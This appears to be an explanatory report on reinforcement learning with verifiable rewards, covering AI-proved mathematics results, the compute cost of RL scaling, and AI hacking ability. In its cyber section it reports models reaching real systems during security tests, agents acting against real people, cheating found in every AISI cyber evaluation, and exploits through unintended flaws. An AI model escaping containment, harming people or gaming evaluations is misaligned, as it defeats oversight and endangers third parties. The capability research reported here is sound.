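A proof has to give the value of k, which is m + n, and cite the rule that 2m + 2n = 2(m + n). Lean checks both steps, and developers can use the result as a reward in training.

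A short program is enough to verify solutions to some problems. Epoch AI's *Open Problems* collects unsolved problems, each with a program that checks solutions. One is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, which is a 668-by-668 grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows match in exactly half their places. Nobody had found one when Epoch AI set the problem, but a computer can check a proposed grid very quickly by comparing its 222,778 pairs of rows.

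Formal proofs can take much more work than ordinary ones. *Complexity and Lean* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog of computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, gives the example of a well-known argument that needs nᵏ/2ⁿ to be less than 1. Mathematicians ignore the small values of n for which this fails (2, 3 and 4 when k is 2), but Lean requires a separate argument for them. Proving in Lean that an obviously fast calculation is fast can be harder still, because the proof must detail how a simple theoretical computer would carry it out.

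A person still has to compare the formal statement with the original problem, but this takes far less work than checking a 200-page proof.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

A party host might have a list of conditions, each met if at least one of three things happens, such as "Ann comes, or Bo comes, or Cy stays away". The host wants to know whether any guest list satisfies every condition. Computer scientists call this problem 3-SAT. With n possible guests there are 2ⁿ lists, or more than 10³⁰ for 100 guests.

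Clever methods avoided trying every list but still took exponential time. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, or ETH, which holds that there is some fixed number c above 0 such that every method needs at least 2^(cn) time for n guests. If c were 0.1, every ten extra guests would at least double the work. Researchers used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems were also hard.

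In October 2026 models at OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted it. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's method, for n variables (the guests) and m conditions, as

(n + m)^O(1) × 2^O(n log log n / √(log n))

The O stands for constants that don't change the overall pattern. The exponent divided by n is roughly log log n / √(log n), which shrinks towards 0 as n grows, so the method eventually beats 2^(cn) for any fixed c > 0.

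The ratio shrinks extremely slowly. With logarithms to base 2 and the hidden constant left out, it is 1 for 65,536 variables and doesn't fall to 0.5 until n reaches 2²⁵⁶, a number with 78 digits. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version of the algorithm with the stated running time tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. No computer could store an input of that size. The result changes what mathematicians know about 3-SAT without making it faster to solve in practice, and it leaves the P versus NP question open.

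According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the proof's central method on 16 October without human input. It wrote 14 million tokens, about as many words as a hundred long novels. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to make the paper clearer.

Both companies produced Lean proofs. OpenAI's proves a slightly weaker running time that still refutes the hypothesis, and Szeider confirmed that its formal statement expresses the intended result. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali soon posted simpler proofs, and *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported another a month later. Impagliazzo and Paturi themselves agreed to study OpenAI's proof with Ryan Williams. The simpler proofs show that people could understand and simplify the idea once a model had found it.

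### Points one unit apart

People played a larger part in checking a result from May 2026. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A 10-by-10 grid with unit spacing has 180 such pairs among its 100 points. Other arrangements have more, but Erdős conjectured that the maximum number grows only slightly faster than n. For any fixed ε above 0, it would stay below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough.

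An internal OpenAI model disproved this conjecture by constructing arrangements with more pairs than it allows. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. The Decoder reports that the proof used tools from a distant field, and that the mathematician Timothy Gowers would have accepted it for the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, "without any hesitation". Another mathematician, Thomas Bloom, was a little less surprised once he learned that the result was a disproof and saw the construction.

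His reaction reflects a common view that machines find counterexamples more easily than proofs. A model can try many constructions and keep one that works, whereas a proof has to cover every case. If AI had mostly found counterexamples, its success would be weaker evidence of its ability to reason.

### Hundreds of results

The results of the following months don't fit that explanation. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts only 78 of the 372 results (21%) as counterexamples. OpenAI fully solved 63% of the problems and proved special cases of another 27%.

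The model fully solved about 6% of the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI had given it. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results. Within days the company had withdrawn 3 of the proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics.

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had fallen in the six months before December 2026, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for one year was four. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. By this measure, AI was slightly less inclined towards counterexamples than people were.

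One of those problems was the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous in mathematics. It concerns the points where a certain function equals zero, which determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. According to the hypothesis, all the important points lie on a single line, where a coordinate called the real part is 1/2. OpenAI's October release included a proof that none of these points has a real part above 7/8. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the full hypothesis with internal Claude models.

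### How much of it was already in the text?

No model could have copied these proofs from its training text, because nobody had written them. In some cases, most of what people had written supported the opposite conclusion. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) includes a draft from two years earlier about two other beliefs that AI has since overturned. One was that no method could find three numbers that add up to zero in a list of n numbers in substantially fewer than n² steps. The draft describes this belief as widely held, mainly because many people had tried and failed to find a faster method.

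In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, the mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood suggests that people made little progress on Erdős's problem because they thought his conjecture was true. A model that puts equal effort into proving and disproving a statement has an advantage here, but that advantage doesn't require any new mathematical ideas.

Much of the material in the proofs does come from people. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work in mathematics, told Scientific American that the model behind the Erdős result had not invented anything fundamentally new. Anthropic's paper on 3-SAT cites 92 earlier works. The mathematician Roman Sauer says in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that he found a technique from his own papers in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". He calls the solutions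 deeply creative.

That is what one would expect if models had learned the steps from human text and practice had made them much better at combining them. Combining known steps doesn't make the results trivial, since people do most mathematics that way too. Some open problems may also have been easier than their reputation suggested. In another article in Scientific American, Andrew Sutherland of MIT suggests that experts avoid a problem once it is known to be hard, and so miss easy solutions. This could explain some of the 6% that OpenAI's model solved, but hardly the Riemann hypothesis, which generations of mathematicians had worked on.

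The dispute over another result shows why outsiders need to know what a model was given. In September OpenAI announced that its agents had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time. The proof passed Lean, which can check whether a proof is correct but not where its ideas came from. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports questions about whether unpublished work by outside mathematicians had played a part.

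### Solving and understanding

Three days after that announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected to AI companies using famous problems as a benchmark. In their declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), they accept that models can solve major problems but call solving them "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a good measure of progress because it required people to develop new ideas, which others then studied, simplified and taught. The medallists fear that large numbers of true-or-false answers will damage that process.

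Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that standards of understanding have always changed. Mathematicians already accept computer-assisted proofs, as well as arguments too long for any one person to absorb. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for the October results but expected people to find uses once they understood the ideas.

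The medallists' point also applies to RLVR. Lean checks only whether a proof is correct, so training against it doesn't favour arguments that explain something or help with other problems. A model might become excellent at proving given statements while improving much less at choosing which statements are worth proving. The results so far are weak evidence about how well models choose, because people had selected the famous problems long before.

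### Which part of the training deserves the credit?

The mathematical results show that today's methods combined can produce abilities beyond published human work, but not how much RLVR contributed. OpenAI's pretraining had also improved unusually quickly since February 2026, and the new models could use more inference compute, the computation a model does while working on a problem.

Inference compute clearly mattered for some results. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI used 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem. Most of the October results needed much less. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, they came from one prompt to one agent. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each cost $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each of the 372 results cost about $1,100 to $11,000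 with failures included, much less than a mathematician's annual salary.

Changing the model also made a large difference. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen describes a problem he left open in 2016, about how quickly players' chances fall when they must win many copies of a quantum game at once. He tried OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the problem, and it made little progress. About a month later, he received a proof produced by a newer OpenAI model. The proof started from his paper and went past the limits of his method. The newer model may have had better pretraining, more reinforcement learning or simply more time to work, and we can't tell from this comparison how much each contributed.

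A cleaner experiment would give a base model and the finished model the same open problems, the same number of tokens and the same proof checker. If the base model also found many of the proofs, RLVR would mostly have reduced the compute needed to find them. Outsiders can't run this test because the companies keep their strongest base models private.

Even if the elicitation view is right, these results make it less reassuring. Models had learned enough from human text to solve, after further training, problems that people had failed to solve for decades. A data wall might stop the limit on their abilities from rising, but that limit would still be above the level of the mathematicians who wrote the text.

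Proof checkers may also let developers raise the limit on what their models can prove. A company can spend heavily to find a few difficult proofs, discard any that Lean rejects, and train its next model on the rest. Yue and colleagues' distillation result suggests that a model can gain new abilities from such text. The next model could then search for harder proofs, much as AlphaZero learned from games it had played against itself. This would still depend on finding problems that the current model can only just solve. If an important idea is missing from both the human text and the model's own proofs, more rounds of training might never produce it.

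## How much compute further gains would take

Even with a sound verifier and a good supply of problems, practice uses computing power and gives a model very little information in return. The amount of information per unit of computing power depends on how often the model succeeds and how long each attempt takes.

### One bit per attempt

One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely. A verifier that reports only pass or fail therefore supplies at most one bit per rollout, and less when the result is easy to guess. If a model passes with probability p, the average is

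H(p) = −p log₂(p) − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This quantity is the entropy of the result. If a model passes half the time, each attempt provides one bit of information. If it passes once in a hundred attempts, nearly every result is a predictable failure, and the average drops to 0.08 bits. The average is the same if it passes 99 times in a hundred. The table assumes rollouts of 10,000 tokens.

| Success rate | Bits per attempt | Tokens written per bit |
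|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 10,000 |
| 10% or 90% | 0.47 | 21,000 |
| 1% or 99% | 0.08 | 124,000 |
| 0.1% or 99.9% | 0.011 | 880,000 |

Pretraining supplies far more information per token than training on automatically checked answers, because every token of text corrects the model. In his essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Toby Ord calculates that a token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 can teach a model at most about 16 bits. A partly trained model can already guess much of what comes next, so he puts the figure at about 3 bits for most of pretraining. DeepSeek-R1 wrote about 12,000 tokens for each AIME problem. If checking the final answer supplies one bit per 10,000 tokens, that is 0.0001 bits per token, or 30,000 times less than pretraining. For an agent that writes a million tokens before a program checks its work, it is about 3 million times less.

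The marks on DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts supplied at most one bit each, or about two-thirds of a megabyte in total. Its pretraining text supplied about 5.5 terabytes, assuming 3 bits per token. Yet training on these marks raised its AIME score fivefold.

### Why a few bits can be enough

Beren Millidge offers an explanation in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), which he labels speculative. He observes that reinforcement learning often produces clear gains within ten training steps, whereas ten steps of pretraining achieve almost nothing. He thinks this is because the verifier's single bit is entirely about whether the task succeeded, while pretraining penalises a model for every token it fails to predict, and most tokens have little to do with success. For example, learning whether a mathematician will write "hence" or "therefore" doesn't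 help much in finding a proof.

Millidge supports this by comparing reinforcement learning with training a model to imitate its own successful attempts, which gives it a signal on every token. If the number of bits were what mattered, imitation should easily beat reinforcement learning, but he reports that it does worse. The comparison is imperfect because reinforcement learning also uses the failed attempts, which imitation throws away.

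A few well-targeted bits of information are enough only when the model is already close to succeeding. Millidge accepts that they could never teach a model English from scratch. Developers therefore often add a stage called mid-training, in which the model learns to predict text resembling the tasks it will later practise. This raises its success rate before reinforcement learning begins, but it means developers again need suitable text.

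Reinforcement learning provides only about one bit of information per attempt, which takes little room to store, and engineers already make use of this. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, a guide to widely used training software, advises that reinforcement learning usually needs only a small adapter, a set of extra parameters that developers train while leaving the rest of the model unchanged.

Ord acknowledges that his figures are upper limits, and that much of what models learn in pretraining, such as the exact wording of a hasty online comment, is nearly worthless. He suspects that the shortage of information limits the breadth of what models learn more than the depth. If he is right, RLVR will keep improving models in the subjects that companies choose, with fewer unexpected gains elsewhere. The shortage would then do little to slow gains in hacking ability, which companies can train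 directly.

### Reading OpenAI's charts

Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?*, published on 20 October 2025, examines how quickly models improve as companies use more compute for reinforcement learning. Ord uses two charts that OpenAI published with o1. One plots accuracy on the AIME competition against the compute used for reinforcement learning, and the other plots it against inference compute. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, but their logarithmic spacing shows that each covers roughly a hundredfold increase.

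Over that range, more inference compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while more reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. The reinforcement learning line is about half as steep, so going from 20% to 80% takes two tenfold increases in inference compute (100 times as much) but four in reinforcement learning compute (10,000 times as much). More generally, multiplying reinforcement learning compute by R raises accuracy about as much as multiplying inference compute by √R.

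The 10,000 is a round number. Extending o1's 33-point gain in a straight line gives about 4,000. A later chart that extends through o3's training shows accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% over four tenfold increases in compute, which gives about 7,000.

Ord also compared finished models. OpenAI used about ten times as much reinforcement learning for o3 as for o1, and o1 needed about three times as many tokens to match o3, as the rule predicts. On tests of programming and science, o3 needed about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5. This second check is weak because OpenAI has not said how much reinforcement learning GPT-5 received, and Ord inferred another tenfold increase partly because it would fit the pattern.

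Ord then compared reinforcement learning with pretraining. Each model from GPT-2 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the one before. Earlier research suggests that matching the gain from one model to the next takes about 1,000 times as much inference compute. Under Ord's rule, matching it through reinforcement learning would take about a million times as much reinforcement learning compute.

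### Why the early gains were cheap

Companies could accept such poor returns because they started with so little reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used only 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining, according to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025). If pretraining uses 1 unit of compute and reinforcement learning uses s, doing ten times as much reinforcement learning multiplies the total by (1 + 10s)/(1 + s).

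| Cost of reinforcement learning before the increase | Cost after a tenfold increase | Effect on total training cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of pretraining | 10% of pretraining | 1.09 times |
| 10% of pretraining | Equal to pretraining | 1.8 times |
| Equal to pretraining | 10 times pretraining | 5.5 times |
| 10 times pretraining | 100 times pretraining | 9.2 times |

In the third row, the total rises from 1 + 1 = 2 to 1 + 10 = 11, a factor of 5.5. A chart xAI showed in July 2025 suggested that its Grok 4 model had already reached that row's starting point, and Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far behind. He expected perhaps one more tenfold increase to be worthwhile, followed by "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling".

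A million times Grok 4's total training compute is far out of reach. xAI trained the model on 200,000 processors. Ord calculates that the company would need to replace every processor with five data centres of 200,000 processors each, and that the training would use five years of the world's electricity.

The remaining option is to use more compute at inference. Ord found that most of the improvement in the first reasoning models came from using much longer chains of reasoning, about 30 times longer in one example. In the abstract of *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, an academic version of the essay, he predicts that most further gains from this approach will require models to write many times more reasoning tokens. Unlike the one-time cost of training, a company pays for those tokens every time somebody uses the model.

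His rule allows a comparison between the costs of more training and more inference. Once reinforcement learning costs as much as pretraining, increasing it tenfold adds 4.5 times the original total training cost. Getting the same gain from inference multiplies running costs by about 3.2, which adds 2.2 times the original running cost. The two options cost the same when a company spends about twice as much on running a model as it did on training it, so more training can still make sense for a very popular model. For one difficult theorem, running the existing model for longer is cheaper.

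### Thin data and better methods

In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026), Epoch AI agreed that inference is often the cheaper way to improve results on tasks a model can already do, and that harder tasks tend to need longer outputs. But it doubted that anyone could conclude much from a few points on charts without numbers. OpenAI also had little reason to train o1 and o3 efficiently while reinforcement learning was such a small part of the total cost.

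The conclusion depends heavily on the slope. A model that gains 15 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute needs 10,000 times more compute to go from 20% to 80%, while one that gains 30 points needs only 100 times more. Epoch AI points out that the best method in the experiments by Khatri and colleagues improved more than twice as fast as GRPO, although on a far smaller scale than o1 or o3.

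The shortage of information per token doesn't by itself determine the slope of reinforcement learning's curve. If reinforcement learning were always 10,000 times less efficient than pretraining, its curve on a logarithmic chart would lie further to the right but be just as steep. For the curve to be shallower, efficiency has to fall faster during reinforcement learning than during pretraining. Longer rollouts could cause this, since a model that learns to reason at length writes more tokens for each bit it receives. It is unclear how much of the difference in slope they explain.

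Epoch AI also disputed how long high running costs would last. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million. Each token cost more, but the total cost still fell by about two-thirds in eight months. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that the cost of a given level of ability falls five- to tenfold a year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 would cost $500 two years later. But cheap models often do better on benchmarks than in ordinary use, so the real fall may be smaller.

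### Where the curves flatten

A straight line cannot describe accuracy for long, because accuracy can't pass 100%. Khatri and colleagues instead fitted an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R(C) is the success rate after an amount of compute C, R₀ is the starting rate, and A is the ceiling the model would approach with unlimited practice. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. If B is 2, the model has made 90% of the possible gain at three times C_mid and 99% at ten times C_mid, after which more compute adds almost nothing.

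The researchers used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is an hour's work by one specialised processor). Their longest run used 100,000 GPU-hours to train a model with 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 mathematics problems. A curve fitted to the first half of the run closely predicted the second half. The run was large for a published experiment, but Grok 4's 200,000 processors could supply 100,000 GPU-hours in thirty minutes.

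The ceiling depended on the method. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised it from 52% to 61% in one comparison. Larger batches of problems and longer attempts also raised it, although both slowed progress at first. A bigger model, Llama 4 Scout, overtook the smaller model's results with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. A company whose training has stopped producing gains may therefore be able to restart progress by changing the method or the model, without another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute.

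It is hard to predict from early results when gains from more compute will level off. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a 14-billion-parameter model, one on mathematics and the other on mathematics and code. Over the first 200 steps, a straight line on a logarithmic scale and an S-curve often fitted the results almost equally well. When training continued to step 350, nearly doubling the compute, the copy trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the other levelled off. OpenAI's nearly straight lines therefore don't show how much further the trend would have continued.

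Results from one subject may not apply to another. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, trained game-playing programs, not language models, and used small runs to forecast the results of runs up to 100 times larger. The forecasts worked in both games tested, but only after the researchers replaced raw scores with Elo ratings, which come from comparing players with one another. In one game, Craftax, the best model size briefly shrank as compute increased. The researchers doubt that every environment has a scaling law.

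### Matching the budget to the task

The cost of practice also depends on how long the developer lets each attempt run. Wachi, Kinoshita and colleagues (2026), in *A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, describe this with a single ratio:

ξ = H / E[T]

H is the maximum number of tokens in an attempt, and E[T] is the average number the model needs to reach its first correct solution. If the model needs 10,000 tokens on average and the limit is 2,000, then ξ, the ratio of H to E[T], is 0.2. Most attempts reach the limit before they succeed, and the model learns little from them. At a limit of 200,000, ξ is 20 and nearly every attempt succeeds, so each round of training adds little. In the researchers' experiments, learning was most efficient when ξ was between 1.5 and 2.0, which in this example is a limit of 15,000 to 20,000 tokens.

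As the model improves, it needs fewer tokens, so ξ rises. Moving to tasks with longer solutions lowers ξ again, but those tasks eventually need longer attempts. If solutions become ten times longer, each pass-or-fail result takes about ten times as many tokens. The theory excludes problems that the base model has no realistic chance of solving, so it describes the compute needed to improve an ability the model already has.

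Pretraining also affects how much compute further gains take. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* using chess, where they could control everything a model had learned. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games, then trained them with reinforcement learning on puzzles with a single best move at each step.

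Models that predicted human games better also solved more puzzles after the same amount of reinforcement learning. Those pretrained on more games gained more from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning. The researchers found the same pattern in a 1-billion-parameter language model pretrained on 10 billion to 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text. These models are tiny by commercial standards, but the results suggest that a shortage of text could reduce the gains from reinforcement learning without ending them.

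Shen and colleagues also looked for the best share of a given compute budget to devote to reinforcement learning. For a chess model with 20 million parameters, that share rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. Companies with more compute may therefore have reason to shift towards reinforcement learning even while they still have plenty of training text.

### What happened in 2026

Ord is still right that once practice makes up half the cost of training, doing ten times more of it is expensive. He also wrote that pretraining had stalled and that companies might have lost the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence, but this broader forecast has held up less well. Within months, OpenAI's pretraining was improving at seven times its earlier rate, and by October one of the company's models was solving open mathematical problems for an estimated few hundred dollars per attempt.

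Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (April 2026) shows why the causes of a model's gains are hard to separate. Meta reported that the model's success rate rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of reinforcement learning steps, and that it also improved on tasks it had not been trained on. But Meta had also rebuilt its pretraining, which could now match the abilities of the earlier Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute. It also penalised long reasoning during reinforcement learning, which at one stage taught the model to solve competition problems with far fewer tokens. Meta did not publish how much each change contributed. Its chart counts steps instead of compute, so readers can't tell whether later steps used more compute.

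The public evidence rules out some simple explanations. GPT-5.2 matched o4-mini's FrontierMath score with about a ninth of the tokens, so longer thinking can't explain that gain. Better pretraining can't explain why o3 was so much more capable than GPT-4o, since the two predicted text about equally well. But for the strongest models of 2026, outsiders can't tell whether companies used much more reinforcement learning or got more from each unit of it, because the companies don't publish how much they used or how quickly performance improved with it. If the chess results apply to large models, it may be impossible to divide the credit precisely between pretraining and reinforcement learning, because better pretraining makes the same amount of reinforcement learning more effective.

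### The limit that remains

When text is not the constraint, the remaining limit is mostly on the speed of progress, which depends on how quickly companies can add computing power and improve their methods. Nesov estimated that the computing power of the largest training systems grows 3.55-fold a year, a rate at which a tenfold increase takes about 1.8 years. He expects growth to slow to 1.4-fold a year once spending levels off, and a tenfold increase would then take almost seven years. Under Ord's rule, a tenfold increase would help about as much as letting a model think three times longer. The million-fold increase he equates with a new GPT generation would take about 11 years at the faster rate and 41 at the slower one. Better methods could shorten these times considerably.

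Teaching a model one skill can take much less compute. The experiments with very small models on puzzle games suggested that a model needs about 35,000 attempts for a 50% chance of learning something it initially manages once in 1,000 tries. If each attempt takes a million tokens and the model has 450 billion active parameters, Nesov's guess for Anthropic's Opus 4 models, then 35,000 attempts would take about 9 × 10²² operations, at six operations per parameter for each token. That is roughly a thousandth of a training run of 10²⁶ operations.

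If the model starts by succeeding only once in a million tries, the same calculation gives 9 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly as much as the entire run. Both figures understate the compute needed, because processors work less efficiently when a model writes tokens one at a time. But the thousandfold difference between them comes entirely from how often the model succeeds at the start. A company could separately train many dangerous skills that start at the higher success rate. For skills that start at the lower rate, it would probably do better to improve the base model or find some worked examples first.

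## Cyber operations

Hacking is one of the dangerous skills that models can easily improve through practice, because they already succeed often enough to learn from their attempts. A model that can write and repair software can also recognize many of the ways software fails. Further practice can help more at some stages of an attack than at others, because some stages are much easier to rehearse and check.

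### The stages of an attack

An attacker who wants to take over a company's network usually has to find a flaw in its software and write a working exploit, an input or program that uses the flaw to do something forbidden. The attacker then moves from the first computer to more valuable ones while trying to avoid notice.

| Stage | Can a program check success? | Can a model practise safely at scale? |
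|---|---|---|
| Finding a flaw | Partly: it can confirm many flaws but can't count the ones a search missed | Yes, on private copies of software |
| Writing an exploit | Yes, by testing whether the exploit gains a forbidden power | Yes, on private copies of software |
| Moving through a network | Yes, if the goal is to reach a hidden secret | Yes, in simulated networks, but these take months to build and need tight containment |
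| Avoiding detection | Only against automatic alarms | Poorly, because nobody can copy or reset human defenders |

Software flaws that have already been fixed make good exercises for the first stage. In CyberGym, a test built from 1,507 of them, the model must produce an input that crashes the faulty program but not the repaired version. New flaws have no repaired version to compare with, and many serious ones never cause a crash. For example, a website can show one customer another customer's bills without crashing, and a checker can catch this only if someone has specified who may see which bills.

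Exploits have the best verifiers. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes ExploitBench, a test that uses 41 repaired flaws in the engine that runs web pages' code in Chrome. A program, not a person or language model, checks for 16 separate powers that an exploit might give an attacker, the greatest of which is running any code they like. For the harder powers, the program repeats its challenge with the computer's memory arranged differently each time, so an exploit with a memorised answer fails.

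A larger test, ExploitGym, has 898 flaws and hides a flag behind each one. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview captured 226 flags within the two-hour limit, but only 157 of them through the flaw the testers had described. The testers used a language model to exclude the other 69 from the score. A developer training a model to attack systems might still count them, because the model did break in.

To test how well models move through a network, the AI Security Institute (AISI) builds cyber ranges, simulated networks that the tester can restore after each attempt. One range, The Last Ones, has about 20 computers and 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. A program can count the steps a model finishes, so partial credit is easy to give.

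Keeping the practice inside the range is harder. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests over the summer of 2026, usually by simple means. The Hugging Face break-in was the best-known case. In a routine AISI test, agents took sustained action against real people and organisations. Training could involve many thousands more attempts than testing, so even rare escapes would add up.

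### What Claude Mythos Preview could do

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from general release because the model was good at attacking software. The company gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing, which offered up to $100 million in credits for finding and repairing flaws in important software.

In its April tests, the AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview solved 73% of its expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete a year earlier. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated network attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It finished an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms.

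Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen tests, most of them measuring exploits, into a single index. It estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had concluded that the two models were equally good, partly because they relied on results from an earlier version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored close to the maximum on the older tests.

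The newer tests showed differences between the models. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview gained full control in 21 of the 41 cases, while no other model gained full control in any of them under the same conditions. In one case, the publicly known exploits worked only some of the time, but Mythos Preview wrote one that worked nearly every time. Seunghyun Lee, who helped build the test, had privately considered the same approach and dismissed it as too complex. He said there was no public information about the technique.

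That exploit suggests that models can go beyond what people have published about hacking, as they have in mathematics. Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic also tested models on 12 thefts from smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. The thefts became known after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have read about them. Given eight tries at each theft, Mythos Preview reproduced all 12 in simulation and took about $35 million. The next best model took about $20 million.

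Published accounts of old flaws may still help models exploit them. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench. It scored 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. Astra may have learned about the older flaws from its training text, or the newer flaws may be harder to exploit. Even so, 39% is a high score on flaws that people had written very little about.

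It is less clear how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws. Among 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws made public was 142% above its 2025 average in April and 262% above in May. But Glasswing had greatly increased spending on the search for flaws, and Epoch AI notes that older models might have found many of the same ones with the same budget. The security startup AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to advertise Mythos Preview.

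Curl, a widely used program for transferring data, was a harder test because other AI tools had already searched its code. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Elsewhere, companies said that it raised few false alarms, partly because it could write an exploit to confirm that a suspected flaw was real. A model's skill at exploiting flaws can thus provide a verifier for its search for them.

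### How fast the skill grew

AISI also measures time horizons. It estimates how long each of its capture-the-flag tasks would take a human expert, then calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the best models' time horizon doubled every 4.7 months from late 2024 to February 2026, or grew about 5.9 times a year. In November 2025, AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months, or growth of about 2.8 times a year.

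At the faster rate, going from 16 minutes to eight hours would take about 23 months. Mythos Preview appeared about seven months after Sonnet 4.5. On every attempt, it solved all six of AISI's tasks longer than eight hours. AISI could not measure the model's time horizon accurately because the longest task was only 12 hours.

The method has other weaknesses. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest. It also limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to compare old and new models, and this limit understates what the new models can do. Cheating can inflate scores, and AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. But removing any single model from the data still gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the fast trend before Mythos Preview does not depend on one model's result.

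### By-product or direct training?

Anthropic said that Mythos Preview's hacking skill was a by-product of better coding, reasoning and autonomy. Beren Millidge suspects instead that Mythos Preview was the first model Anthropic had seriously trained to carry out attacks. He points to its scores, which rose enormously in hacking, substantially in programming and less in most other subjects. He thinks a sharp rise in one skill usually comes from training aimed at it. Anthropic had also built hacking tests for its safety checks and could have turned them into training environments with little extra work.

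Millidge has no inside information, and Anthropic knows what it trained the model on, so its statement is stronger evidence than his reading of the scores. General improvement can also produce a sharp rise that makes a model appear to have suddenly learned to hack, because small gains in reliability multiply over a long attack, as they do over a long mathematical solution. If a model's reliability rose from 90% to 98% per step, its chance of finishing a 32-step attack would rise from about 3% to about 52%.

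AISI's trends fit this explanation fairly well. Using METR's results, AISI calculated that time horizons for software engineering were doubling every 4.2 months, close to its own estimate of 4.7 months for hacking. If the same general improvements drive both, we would expect similar rates. But adding Mythos Preview to the software data shortens the doubling time only to 4.0 months, while in hacking the model far exceeded the trend. This slightly favours Millidge, though the evidence is weak because one extra model rarely changes a fitted trend by much.

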